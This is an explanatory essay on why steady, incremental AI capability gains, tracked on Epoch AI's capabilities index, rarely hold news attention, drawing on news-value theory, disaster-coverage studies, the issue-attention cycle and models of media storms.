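# Why incremental AI capability gains struggle to win sustained news attention

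## What is an incremental AI gain, and what would sustained attention to it look like?

An incremental AI capability gain is an improvement small enough to look minor beside the previous model, though many such gains add up to a large change. AI companies improve their systems mostly in this way, releasing a somewhat better version every few weeks or months. News organisations report what happened today or this week. A change spread over two years doesn't happen on any particular day, so it can pass without an editor ever having to cover it.

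Capability here means what an AI system can do, as shown by tests or by use. Most of the tests are benchmarks, standard sets of tasks researchers use to score and compare models. A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, so the label keeps moving to newer models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* applies "our new frontier model" to what the version number suggests is a modest update. Alignment is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend and value. Progress in capability does not guarantee progress in alignment, and much of the worry about AI is that capability may advance faster than alignment.

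Benchmark scores measure capability only indirectly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own office work, including graphic design and research planning. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models earned 65% of the marks on average. It attributes the gap between scores and useful work to how benchmarks are built (against earlier models rather than human workers, and from tasks that are easy to grade) and to developers training models for the tests. Two stronger models came out in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that they also fell short of the standard Epoch sets for its employees. A rising score is therefore good evidence that models are improving, but weaker evidence of what they can now do in an office.

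### A steady gain in numbers

A single benchmark can no longer separate the best models once they get nearly everything right. This now happens fast. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists 98% on one set of very hard mathematics problems and 99.9% on a well-known reasoning test. A reporter who followed either test would have seen scores rise and then level off while the models kept improving.

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get round this. Epoch AI merges scores from many benchmarks, 41 of them in mid-2026, into one scale of general capability. The method, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) sets out, treats each benchmark as an S-shaped curve:

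expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability exactly matches the difficulty scores 50%. Epoch estimates all these values together rather than setting the difficulties by hand, and it links the benchmarks through models tested on more than one. If a model has scores on both an old, easy benchmark and a new, hard one, those scores help place both benchmarks, and every other model tested on either, on the same scale.

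Epoch AI set the scale of its index by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, at 130 and GPT-5, a 2025 model, at 150. The scale has no meaningful zero, so it makes no sense to describe a gain as "up 3 per cent". Epoch intends a 10-point rise to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, although that evenness comes from the assumptions of the statistical model behind the index and nobody can measure it directly. Epoch noted that, when it launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the "time horizon". This measure, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, is how long a task (in human working time) a model can complete about half the time.

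Epoch AI has also listed each model that set a record on the index since September 2024. That month, OpenAI released the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The last column is calculated by subtraction.

| Record-setting model | Released | Score | Gain on previous record |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.64 | – |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.67 | 6.03 |
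| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 144.63 | 1.96 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.06 | 2.43 |
| o3-pro | June 2025 | 147.51 | 0.45 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.00 | 2.49 |
| GPT-5 Pro | October 2025 | 150.29 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.06 | 2.77 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.07 | 2.01 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.22 | 1.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.55 | 2.33 |
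| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.71 | 3.16 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.48 | 0.77 |

Half of the gains are about two points or less. Every gain after the first is small enough that the margins of error for the old and new records overlap. (GPT-5 has no margin because it is a fixed point of the scale, but its score falls within its neighbours' margins.) A careful reporter on launch day could hardly have been sure from these scores alone that the new model was better. But the score clearly rose between the top row and the bottom one, by almost 26 points in 21 months, and even the nearest edges of those two margins are 21 points apart.

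A straight line fitted to these records rises 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the non-reasoning models that preceded and overlapped with them. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which split the data at April 2024 and went further back, found that the rate rose from about 8 points a year to about 15. Both show a marked speed-up but differ on its size. If 5 points still corresponded to a doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year would mean nearly three doublings a year. But Epoch gave that conversion only for the time of the launch, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

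Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026. It scored 174 on the index, beating the previous record of 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The five-point gain is larger than most new records bring and equals about four months' progress at the usual rate. Epoch's trend line, projected forward from June, gave 168 for that week with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174, so the new score was at the very top of the range. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called the jump notable but "just one data point", which seems right. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra joined Fable 5.2 at the top of the index later that month.

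In early December, *Welcome to December 6, 2026* (Wissner-Gross, 2026) repeated a social media post that gave an unreleased Claude a higher score, 186.3. The same post gave Fable 5.2 a score of 179.4, so the scores can't be on Epoch's scale, and 174 remains the figure to use.

Comparing news coverage with this trend is complicated because the scores change after publication, as Epoch re-estimates all of them when new results come in. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reported an initial score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, which had risen to 169 by November. That revision is bigger than most of the gains in the table.

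The size of a gain also depends on who measures it, and model names are a poor guide to it. OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as "a new generation of intelligence", and on Epoch's index it first scored 4 points above its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026), from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, recorded no gain on the firm's own index. Both models scored 61, though the new one used fewer tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) later reported a 5-point gain for GPT-6.2 Astra, whose name suggests a minor revision.

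There is some argument about which companies produced this trend. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that the speed-up of 2024 was OpenAI's, and that Anthropic's models showed no such speed-up until late 2025, when they made a similar jump. On that reading, the smooth line at the frontier combines gains that different companies made at different times. No single company's announcements would cover the whole trend, and each company has reason to publicise its own part.

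### What counts as attention

"AI gets too little attention" can mean several things, and some of them are plainly false. Four measures are worth keeping apart.

The number of stories is the easiest measure to get, since it only requires counting what a fixed set of outlets publishes in a chosen period. It is also the easiest to misread, because a front-page investigation and a two-line market note each count as one story. Prominence corrects for that by recording where each story ran, such as at the top of a bulletin or deep in the technology pages. An issue can also get enormous coverage in one week and very little over the year. Duration captures this by measuring how long reporting stays above baseline coverage, the level an issue gets between spikes.

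The fourth measure is whether the trend itself is the subject, which someone has to judge by reading the articles because a keyword search can't show it. Suppose forty outlets had covered the release of Fable 5.2, and thirty-eight of them wrote about its price, its rivalry with OpenAI and what it could do for office workers. All forty would be included in the count, but only the other two, which compared the model with those of the previous two years and asked how fast the whole line was improving, would be about the trend. A story doesn't need to mention an index to pass this test, but it does need to treat the latest model as one point in a sequence and say something about the sequence.

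Most news stories need a peg, a dated event that gives an editor a reason to run them now. Sustained attention to incremental gains would mean that stories about the pace of change, some of them prominent, kept appearing even in months without a launch, lawsuit or resignation to serve as a peg. One long feature a year would be too infrequent to qualify, and launch reports would not count, however numerous, because they depend on a peg.

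All four measures describe what journalists publish. Salience describes the audience, and means how important people consider an issue compared with other issues. It differs from opinion, since a person can hold a firm view about AI and still consider rent more important. Heavy coverage may or may not raise salience, so a measure of one can't be used as a measure of the other.

### The puzzle and three ways to test it

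AI as a whole is heavily covered, so the complaint that the press ignores it won't survive a look at any newspaper. The narrower claim is that the cumulative trend in capability, and its bearing on safety, is rarely the story for long. That breaks into three claims, each of which could turn out wrong without the others:

1. Small gains get few stories. This fails if a model that adds two points draws about as much coverage as one that adds six.
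2. The stories that do appear fade quickly. This fails if coverage of a gain stays above its baseline for months, or outlasts coverage of comparable subjects.
3. Coverage follows events rather than the trend. This fails if stories about the pace of AI keep coming in quiet months, or rise and fall with measured progress instead of with launches and scandals.

The first claim is shakier than it looks. Each gain in the table arrived as a product launch, with a date, a press release and a company keen to talk. Even the 0.29 points that GPT-5 Pro added came with a ready-made peg. It's quite possible that small gains get plenty of stories and that hardly any of those stories concern the trend, in which case the first claim is false and the third is true. The two Astra releases offer a rough check. If reporters respond to measured progress, as Artificial Analysis scored it, November's GPT-6.2 should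 have drawn more interest than September's GPT-6. If they respond to names and occasions, it should be the other way round. (Epoch's scores would make this a less clean test, since they do show a gain in September.)

The third claim matters most for safety because it concerns the trend. People working on alignment worry less about a two-point gain on an index than about how capable AI systems will become and whether methods for understanding and controlling them will be ready by then.

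OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers adopt common limits on capability, and that each commit not to cross a limit until it reaches a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's curve of pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. He welcomed shared measures but had reservations about basing a limit on pretraining loss. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would bind itself, and a company that expects its rivals to keep advancing has a reason to do the same.

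Voters and legislators could make such limits harder to ignore, or make them compulsory, and they seem more likely to do so if they know how quickly capability is changing. That link is uncertain, because people could demand action on AI after a single scandal while knowing nothing about the trend, or could follow the trend closely and care more about other things. Still, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* argues that "the public needs more information" while the world considers a slowdown. The company's practice is more mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. The company said the details could help other developers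 go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but a journalist who wanted to check them would not have had access to most of the best evidence.

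## Why does news favour events over trends?

Even when evidence about the pace of AI is public, it gets reported only if journalists choose it over the day's other stories. Media researchers usually explain such choices by news values, which are properties such as surprise or conflict that make journalists more likely to report an event. News values explain much of why slow trends struggle to get reported, but not all of it, because some slow trends are in the news every month.

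### From occurrence to story

Most lists of news values go back to *The Structure of Foreign News* (Galtung and Ruge, 1965), which proposed twelve to explain how events abroad become news at home. The paper compares the world to a mass of radio stations broadcasting at once, and the journalist to a listener turning the dial. The listener cannot hear every station, so what gets heard depends partly on the signal.

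The most relevant news value here is frequency, which "The Structure of Foreign News" (Galtung and Ruge, 1965) defines as the time an event needs to "unfold itself and acquire meaning", not how often it happens. An event is most likely to become news when that time roughly matches the interval between a newspaper's issues. A murder committed after Monday's edition is a complete story by Tuesday's. A dam takes years to build, and newspapers ignore it until the inauguration, which takes an afternoon. According to the study, weeklies and yearbooks partly correct this, because a slower publication suits a slower subject.

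A two-year rise in AI capability resembles the building of the dam, and a model launch resembles its inauguration. Galtung and Ruge foresaw that slow, positive developments could get into the news through public relations, when someone arranges a ceremony that compresses them into a reportable event, preferably with important people present. They worried that readers would get a false idea of how such developments come about, because the long work beforehand goes unreported.

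Threshold, the other news value that bears directly on small gains, means that an event has to be big enough for journalists to notice it. Galtung and Ruge distinguish an event's absolute size from its increase over what came before. In a footnote, they borrow an idea from the psychology of perception, that the stronger a signal is, the more it must change for people to notice. If that holds for news, steady AI progress would get less and less coverage, because after each impressive model the next would have to improve by more to be noticed.

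Some of the remaining ten values help a technical trend get coverage, and others hinder it. Journalists prefer events that have one clear meaning, are culturally close or relevant to readers, and fit expectations while still being surprising. They favour subjects already in the news and items that balance the rest of the page. They also favour elite nations, elite people, named individuals and bad news. It helps that AI companies have famous executives and are mostly based in powerful countries. But no single person is responsible for a trend, and Galtung and Ruge point out that a person can act within a day, while a "structure" is hard to pin down in time. They also suggest that where progress is regarded as normal, journalists will report setbacks and ignore steady improvement.

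An event doesn't need all twelve news values, because strength on one can make up for weakness on another. The theory's term for this is complementarity. If any six of the twelve were enough, there would be 924 possible combinations of six. So the theory predicts that a trend story about the pace of AI can still make the news without an event, but that it will need something else, such as a well-known person or an alarming conclusion. It also predicts that the more dramatic trend stories will be the ones that run.

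On this account, the same preferences operate at each of the seven or eight steps between an event abroad and the printed page, so modest biases compound. In a hypothetical chain of seven people who each pass on 90% of sudden events and 70% of slow developments, about 48% of the sudden events would reach print, compared with 8% of the slow developments.

It is harder to say how much of this is true. Galtung and Ruge warned that their article "hypothesizes rather than demonstrates" these factors, and their evidence was 1,262 cuttings about crises in Congo, Cuba and Cyprus. A sample of crisis coverage can't show whether newspapers neglect trends. *International News*, a later article in the same journal, found most attempts to test the theory unsatisfactory because they had no record of events from outside the media, and without one nobody can tell what editors left out. *International News*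 also questions whether the theory as a whole can be disproved. Complementarity is a large part of the difficulty, since if a seemingly dull story is printed, some compensating strength can be used to explain why.

### What newspapers actually printed

In *What Is News?*, Harcup and O'Neill (2001) looked for the twelve factors in 1,276 lead stories from the news pages of three British newspapers, the *Sun*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Telegraph*, in March 1999. They found frequency in 472 stories (37%), which made it the third most common factor, but they dropped it from their own list.

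"What Is News? Galtung and Ruge Revisited" (2001) left frequency, the fit between an event's timespan and the publication schedule, out of its list of ten news values. Many stories concerned trends, speculation or matters with no clear date. Journalists are also good at picking a small event out of something that unfolds slowly, and the public relations industry times events to suit newspapers. The paper kept threshold but renamed it magnitude, meaning the number of people involved or the potential impact. The other nine values were the power elite, celebrity, entertainment, surprise, good news, bad news, relevance, follow-ups and the newspaper's own agenda.

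This is only a partial refutation. A press officer who times an announcement for the morning papers still meets the frequency condition, as does a reporter who finds a datable incident inside a long story. But the study does undermine the idea that timing is a fixed property of the subject. Incremental AI progress can make the news on an ordinary day if someone stages or finds an event to report.

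Harcup and O'Neill (2016), in *What is news?*, repeated the exercise with 711 lead stories from ten British newspapers, published in November 2014. A story could count under several headings. Bad news appeared in 442, surprise in 345 and entertainment in 332, while 221 were follow-ups to existing stories. Magnitude appeared in only 165, fewer than a quarter. Most stories evidently reach the top of a page for reasons other than importance, so the AI trend may not get there on importance alone.

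The revised list has fifteen news values, including new entries for exclusivity, conflict, drama, striking pictures or sound, and "shareability" on social media. One of the most shared items on Twitter in 2014 was a *Telegraph* graphic of Palestinian children killed by Israeli forces over a period of time. It had no conventional news peg, and the paper cites it as support for an earlier finding that data over time can find an audience if it is drawn well. But this is one item, about deaths in a bitterly contested conflict, so a chart of AI capability might not do nearly as well.

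Both studies examined only published stories, so they cannot show what editors rejected. They also left out features, and the 2016 sample excluded finance and comment pages, where a long article on the pace of AI would be likely to run. The figures therefore describe the front half of a newspaper better than the whole paper.

### Limited room

A story can have every news value on the list and still lose its place to a better one. *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems* (Hilgartner and Bosk, 1988) treats public attention as a scarce resource for which problems compete in "arenas" such as the news media and legislatures. Each arena has a carrying capacity, a limit on how many problems it can deal with at a time. Maratea's *The e-Rise and Fall of Social Problems* explains that a newspaper's capacity is limited by time, money and column space.

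Problems need sustained drama to hold public attention. Attention in one arena also increases attention in others. For example, a legislative hearing makes news, and the coverage encourages another hearing. Geels and Penna (2015), quoted in *Celebrity status*, describe the resulting hierarchy: a few problems become celebrities, a larger number get some attention because professionals and activists work to keep them in view, and most get little.

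On this view, an issue can lose coverage to an election or a war even if the issue itself hasn't changed. The capability trend also competes with other AI stories, because the reporter who might have spent a fortnight on it often also covers AI lawsuits, share prices and data centres.

The internet loosens some of these limits. Maratea found that blogs had more carrying capacity than traditional arenas, and a news site can add pages at almost no cost. But reporters' time is still limited, and the top of a home page holds only a few stories. Limited space probably now affects how prominent a story is more than whether it appears at all.

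### What disasters show about crowding out

In May 1999 a storm in India reportedly killed 278 people. The same day, a month after the Columbine massacre, a pupil at a high school in suburban Atlanta shot and wounded six classmates. American network television covered the shooting extensively and did not cover the storm. A storm of similar size had struck India a year earlier, when there was less other news. The networks covered that one, the US ambassador declared it a disaster two days later, and the victims received American aid, which the victims of the 1999 storm did not.

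Eisensee and Strömberg (2007), in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief*, tested whether that pair of storms was typical. They used a database of 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries from 1968 to 2002. It was compiled without regard to whether American television had mentioned them, so it provided the independent record that tests of news values had lacked. They then searched an archive of evening news on ABC, CBS, NBC and, from 1995, CNN. They counted a disaster as covered if a story naming the country and the type of disaster ran between two days before it and forty days after. The networks covered roughly one disaster in ten, and 85% of those were covered on only one day.

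The type of disaster greatly affected its chance of coverage. The last column below shows how many people would have to die in each type of disaster for it to be as likely to get coverage as a volcanic disaster that killed one person, if the country, date and number of people affected were the same.

| Type of disaster | Number in the data | Share covered | Deaths needed to match one in a volcanic disaster |
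|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 102 | 30% | 1 |
| Earthquake | 559 | 33% | 2 |
| Storm | 1,175 | 14% | 280 |
| Flood | 1,675 | 9% | 674 |
| Epidemic | 737 | 2% | 1,696 |
| Drought | 326 | 4% | 2,395 |
| Cold wave | 114 | 6% | 3,150 |
| Food shortage | 38 | 3% | 38,920 |

The famous figure of 38,920 is an extrapolation. The paper's introduction rounds it to 40,000 and applies it to droughts, but the results table gives it for food shortages, of which there were only 38. After adjustment, a volcanic disaster was 64 percentage points more likely to get coverage than a food shortage. In the paper's model, a tenfold increase in deaths adds about 14 points, so a food shortage would need more than four and a half tenfold increases, or about 39,000 times the deaths, to make up the gap. The standard error on the food-shortage estimate is ten points, and a shift of that size in either direction would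 multiply or divide the figure by about five.

The general pattern, that slow disasters get less news coverage, is more reliable than the exact number. Eisensee and Strömberg quote the head of the US aid agency, who explained that wars and famines offer "fewer spectacular events to report on". But speed can't be the whole explanation. A cold wave ends much sooner than a drought and still gets slightly less coverage, perhaps because there is less to film.

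To isolate crowding out, the researchers used the Olympic Games, which took up airtime but were unrelated to the severity of disasters. The Games averaged 3.6 network stories a day. The researchers also measured "news pressure", the number of minutes a typical bulletin gave to its top three items, averaged over the forty days after each disaster. When the jury acquitted O.J. Simpson of murder in October 1995, the top three items took up sixteen and a half minutes of half-hour programmes.

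A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to make the news and 6 points less likely to receive US relief. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure cut the chance of coverage by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. These effects are large, given that only about 10% of disasters got coverage and 19% got relief. A disaster during the Games needed about three times as many deaths as one on an ordinary day to have the same chance of US relief.

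These results also help estimate how coverage itself affects relief. Severe disasters attract both coverage and aid, so comparing relief for covered and uncovered disasters would be misleading. Crowding out avoids this problem because it reduces coverage for reasons unrelated to a disaster's severity. In the simplest version of the calculation, each extra minute of news pressure lowers the chance of coverage by 1.6 percentage points and the chance of relief by 1.2, so the chance of relief falls by about 0.7 points for each point lost in coverage. With fuller controls, Eisensee and Strömberg estimate that a news story raised the chance of relief by 68 percentage points.

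That estimate applies only to marginal disasters, the ones that television covers only when there is little other news. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have brought aid even without television coverage. Across all disasters, the authors think the average effect is unlikely to exceed 16 points. The 68-point estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 25, and using the Olympics alone gives an impossible 110 points.

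On balance, big news seems to affect relief by crowding other stories out of television coverage, rather than by distracting officials directly. The researchers tested for direct distraction by leaving out the four most politically charged summer Games, and the Olympic effect on relief stayed about the same. They also left out the third of cases each year with the highest news pressure. The estimates were similar in size, although with fewer cases several were no longer statistically significant.

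Much of this does not carry over to AI. Deaths give disasters a rough common measure of severity, so researchers can compare the coverage of two equally severe ones. AI gains have no measure as widely accepted. The method also depends on disasters happening at times unrelated to the television schedule. An AI company picks its launch date and can avoid a busy week, so the same comparison applied to model launches would partly measure how skilfully press offices timed them. The bulletins in the study also had a fixed length, while news sites do not.

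The finding that news coverage affects disaster relief is the one to apply most cautiously to AI. An ambassador could declare a disaster and release up to $25,000 at once. Funding or requiring alignment work takes far longer and involves many more people, some of whom will object. Eisensee and Strömberg also suggest that news may influence foreign policy more than domestic policy, where people have more direct information, and many readers now have their own experience of AI. The finding that coverage depends on what else is happening does apply to AI, and even a very serious development can lose coverage to other news.

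### How a threshold can hide a trend

Suppose that a capability index rises 14 points a year, about the recent pace on Epoch AI's index. Suppose also that editors report a new model only if it beats the previous record by at least 5 points, though no real editor works by such a rule. They run one large story a year if the whole gain arrives in a single release, but none if it arrives in four quarterly releases of 3.5 points each, even though the year's progress is the same.

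The result depends on what editors compare the new model with:

| Editors compare the new model with | One release of 14 points | Four releases of 3.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| The previous record | 1 story | No stories |
| The level when they last ran a story | 1 story | 2 stories a year, each about a 7-point gain |
| The record a year earlier | 1 story | 4 stories a year, each about a 14-point gain |

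The models are the same in every row. An editor who compares each release with the last story covers half of the quarterly releases, while one who compares it with the models of a year earlier covers them all.

Real releases show much the same pattern. Only one of the twelve gains in Epoch's list of record-setting models, from OpenAI's o1, would pass the 5-point test against the previous record. Yet GPT-5 Pro, which made the smallest gain, scored almost 14 points above the record from a year earlier.

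If progress is steady, comparing each model with the one from a year earlier shows a 14-point gain every time, which is large enough to report but soon stops being surprising. The annual comparison is most useful when the pace changes. Suppose quarterly gains rise from 3.5 points to 4.5. Editors who compare each model with the last would still print nothing, because no gain reaches 5 points. But the annual gain would rise from 14 points to 15, 16, 17 and then 18 over the next four releases. Anyone tracking it would have a new story each quarter, and a more important one than any single launch.

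News outlets do cover model launches. The example suggests that their stories might leave out the trend partly because they usually compare a new model with last month's.

### Why unemployment and inflation stay in the news

Journalists regularly report unemployment and inflation, even though both often move in small steps, so news doesn't simply favour the sudden over the slow. If unemployment drifts from 4% to 5% over twenty months, it rises by an average of 0.05 percentage points a month. Because the rate is published to one decimal place, the figure journalists report would stay the same in about half of those months.

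They do so largely because a statistics office has turned the trend into an event by publishing the figure at a known hour on a known day. The release satisfies frequency as well as the dam's inauguration does. It also meets two further news values that Harcup and O'Neill's 2001 article cites from Bell's *The Language of News Media*. Predictability means that journalists are more likely to cover events they can schedule in advance, and prefabrication means that ready-made text, such as a press release, improves a story's chances.

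Monthly economic figures seem to be an exception to Galtung and Ruge's expectation that regular, repetitive events attract less attention than unexpected ones. They probably still make news because the numbers are hard to predict, even though the release dates are known. Economists publish forecasts beforehand, so even "no change" is a surprise if they expected a rise. The standard inflation figure also compares prices with those of a year earlier, so journalists don't have to add the longer view themselves.

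Regular release may also help answer an old objection to the idea of limited carrying capacity. Rogers, Dearing and Chang (1991), in *AIDS in the 1980s*, argued that the idea has difficulty accounting for issues that stay on the news agenda for years. A scheduled statistic doesn't need continuous coverage, because it can drop out of the news for three weeks and return when a new figure is released.

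A regular schedule isn't enough to make a statistic news. The British government publishes monthly figures for brick deliveries, but they seldom lead a bulletin. Figures on prices and jobs matter to nearly every reader, and powerful institutions respond to them. A central bank may raise interest rates after a bad inflation figure, for example, which makes a second story. It's therefore hard to tell how much of the coverage is due to the schedule and how much to the subject. A clean test would need a statistic that moved from irregular to regular publication while public interest in it stayed the same.

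AI capability shares parts of this arrangement, since the subject is relevant to many readers and launches provide dates. But the companies choose those dates, none of the rival indexes is official, and no institution has to make a decision when an index goes up. Most readers also have no forecast in mind, so they can't tell whether a 3-point gain is fast or slow.

Economic reporting also shows a drawback that regular coverage can have. Unemployment figures come from surveys, so a monthly change of a tenth of a percentage point may be sampling error, but it still makes headlines. A monthly AI figure would carry the same risk, so it would be safer to report the change from a year earlier.

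## How long does news attention to a slow-building risk last?

Few slow-building problems have a monthly statistic to bring them back into the news, so much of their coverage comes in bursts. Reporting on a single event usually rises and falls within two or three weeks, but interest in the wider issue can last for years. The level where coverage settles after a burst may matter more than the size of the burst.

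### The issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the classic account of how interest in a problem comes and goes in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Concern about pollution was surging in the United States, and Downs pointed out that public attitudes had changed much faster than the environment itself. Attention to such problems, on this account, passes through five stages, almost always in the same order:

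1. Pre-problem. The harm exists and some experts are already alarmed, but the public pays little attention. Conditions are usually worse now than they will be when people take an interest.
2. Alarmed discovery and enthusiasm. Dramatic events, such as the American riots of 1965 to 1967, make the public aware of the problem. People are alarmed but also confident that society can solve it quickly.
3. Realising the cost. People learn that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices from those who benefit from the present arrangement. Cars cause smog, for example, but they also give millions of people mobility.
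4. Decline. Some people get discouraged, some find the problem too threatening to think about, and others get bored. By then another problem is usually entering its second stage, and it has the advantage of being new.
5. Post-problem. The issue gets less attention, with occasional revivals. But agencies and programmes that governments set up during the second stage tend to survive, and average attention stays higher than it was before the discovery.

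Downs thought that only some problems go through the cycle, and that these generally share three features. Only a minority of people, usually less than 15% of the population, suffer from the problem directly. The arrangements that cause the suffering benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem isn't exciting in itself, or has stopped being exciting, as happened when television no longer showed riots every night.

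Existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects, would easily meet the first two conditions, because nobody has yet suffered such a catastrophe and AI products benefit their users as well as the companies that sell them. It is less clear whether the risk meets the third condition, because AI produces plenty of exciting news, though much of it has little to do with the risk. The theory fits AI badly in one respect, because Downs had in mind problems that were at their worst before the public discovered them. A risk that grows with AI capability would keep increasing as the public lost interest, and would be greater in the fifth stage than in the second.

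Downs also didn't say how long the five stages take. Attention could rise and fall over three weeks or fifteen years and still fit them, so the theory is hard to refute without counts of actual coverage.

### Media storms

In 2014, Boydstun, Hardy and Walgrave defined a media storm as an explosive increase in coverage of one item that then takes up a substantial share of the news for some time. In their data, an issue counted as a storm if its coverage rose by at least 150%, reached at least 20% of a newspaper's total and lasted at least a week. An issue that rose from 8% to 20% of the front page and stayed there for a week would just qualify.

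They applied this test to front pages of the *New York Times* and of *De Standaard*, a Belgian newspaper. Ordinary coverage changed little for long periods, then jumped abruptly, and the jumps soon disappeared. Storms also began abruptly, but coverage then changed more gradually. Storms were concentrated on fewer issues than ordinary news, and in the *New York Times* they lasted 16 days on average.

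Data from two newspapers can't show whether a media storm spreads through the whole press, so *When it Rains, it Pours* (Litterer, Jurgens and Card, 2023) used 4.2 million online articles that 815 outlets published between April 2020 and December 2021. Software grouped the articles into stories. A story counted as a storm if it lasted at least a week and at least five outlets each gave it 3% or more of their output during some three-day period. The study found 98 storms in 21 months, or roughly one a week, and the average storm involved 76 outlets. Storms lasted a mean of 15 days and a median of 11. Average coverage rose quickly for three days, fell steadily until the tenth day and then declined much more slowly.

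These durations describe events better than issues. The software linked two articles directly only if they appeared less than eight days apart, so a story ended when coverage stopped for eight days or more. An issue that returned every few months would appear as several separate stories, or not at all if each burst of coverage was too small.

Thirteen of the storms peaked on or after day 15. Eight of these led up to an event that reporters could anticipate, such as a verdict, an election or a vote in Congress. Coverage of the trial of Derek Chauvin, the police officer who killed George Floyd, peaked 48 days after the story broke, when the jury found him guilty. An expected event can evidently hold journalists' attention for weeks. A court case or a bill about AI might do the same.

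Litterer and colleagues describe two mechanisms that could keep a media storm going. Outlets copy one another, and an outlet that has already covered a story heavily becomes more likely to publish more about it. The second idea draws on German research from 1995. Kepplinger and Habermeier described how a key event can set off a wave of reports about similar events, so that coverage rises relative to the number of events. Brosius and Eps studied attacks on foreigners and asylum seekers in Germany, using four notorious attacks as key events. The federal criminal police had recorded about 15,000 other offences, which gave Brosius and Eps a record from outside the media. Attacks that resembled a key event in their victims, location or type had a better chance of getting into the news.

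This suggests that news outlets could report a small AI advance if it came two weeks after a major AI story, but ignore the same advance if it came six months after. However, the German finding concerns events that resemble the original story. After a security breach at one AI company, editors may well be more willing to report the next breach, but no more willing to report a two-point gain on a capability index.

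### What changes as the coverage fades

Lugos and Gruppi (2026), in *Tracking the Temporal Dynamics of News Coverage of Catastrophic and Violent Events*, collected 126,602 articles about six disasters and six violent attacks in the United States, published from a week before each event to thirty days after it. Coverage peaked on day five, when 8% of the articles about disasters and 9% of those about violence appeared. After ten days, it was back at a baseline of about 3% per day.

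The percentages are shares of all the coverage in a 38-day window, so an even spread would put about 2.6% on each day. A return to the 3% baseline therefore means that the burst was over, though reporters were still writing about the event. The events were also among the deadliest of their kind in recent years, and less deadly ones may well fade sooner.

To measure how the content changed, the researchers turned each article into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They averaged these lists for each day and calculated how far the average moved from one day to the next. It moved most in the first four or five days. Early reports of shootings were full of words such as "police" and "victims". By day five, "firearm", "racism" and "extremism" had become more prominent, and by day thirty "legislation" had too. After disasters, coverage shifted from evacuation and deaths towards federal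 aid.

Discussion of causes and remedies therefore grew as a share of the coverage while the total shrank. If AI coverage follows the same pattern, articles about what an incident means for safety would be most prominent after many readers had lost interest. The study included no technology stories, so this is only a guess.

### A simple model of spikes and baseline

A simple formula treats coverage as a steady baseline plus spikes that decay exponentially:

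stories on day t = B + the sum of A × 2^(−(t − s)/h) over all spikes so far

B is the baseline, A is the height of a spike, and s is the day the spike begins. The half-life, h, is the number of days a spike takes to lose half its height. The numbers in the examples below are illustrative.

If a spike of 100 stories a day has a half-life of five days, it falls to 50 after five days and 25 after ten. After thirty days, or six half-lives, it contributes fewer than 2 stories a day (100 ÷ 64 ≈ 1.6).

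The next comparison is between one such spike every four weeks and a weekly spike a quarter of the size. Both patterns have a baseline of zero and have been running long enough to include what remains of earlier spikes.

| | Spike of 100 every four weeks | Spike of 25 every week |
|---|---|---|
| Average stories a day | 28 | 28 |
| Busiest day | 102 | 40 |
| Quietest day | 2 | 18 |
| Days in each four weeks with more than 50 stories | 6 | 0 |
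| Days in each four weeks with fewer than 10 stories | 11 | 0 |

Monthly spikes and weekly ones add up to the same total coverage here, but readers would experience them differently. The monthly spikes work better if people notice an issue only when it dominates the news, while the weekly ones are better for keeping it in view. Frequent small AI stories could therefore add up to a lot of coverage without ever producing a day when everybody was talking about them.

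The model simplifies how coverage fades. Lugos and Gruppi's figures imply a half-life of between three and four days in the first days after the peak. Litterer and colleagues found that coverage declined more slowly after day ten, which a single half-life can't reproduce. Coverage of a trial that builds towards a verdict doesn't fit the model at all. The model also assumes that the baseline stays fixed. The 100-story spike produces about 770 stories in total, but if it also permanently raised the baseline by 2 stories a day, that would add another 730 within a year.

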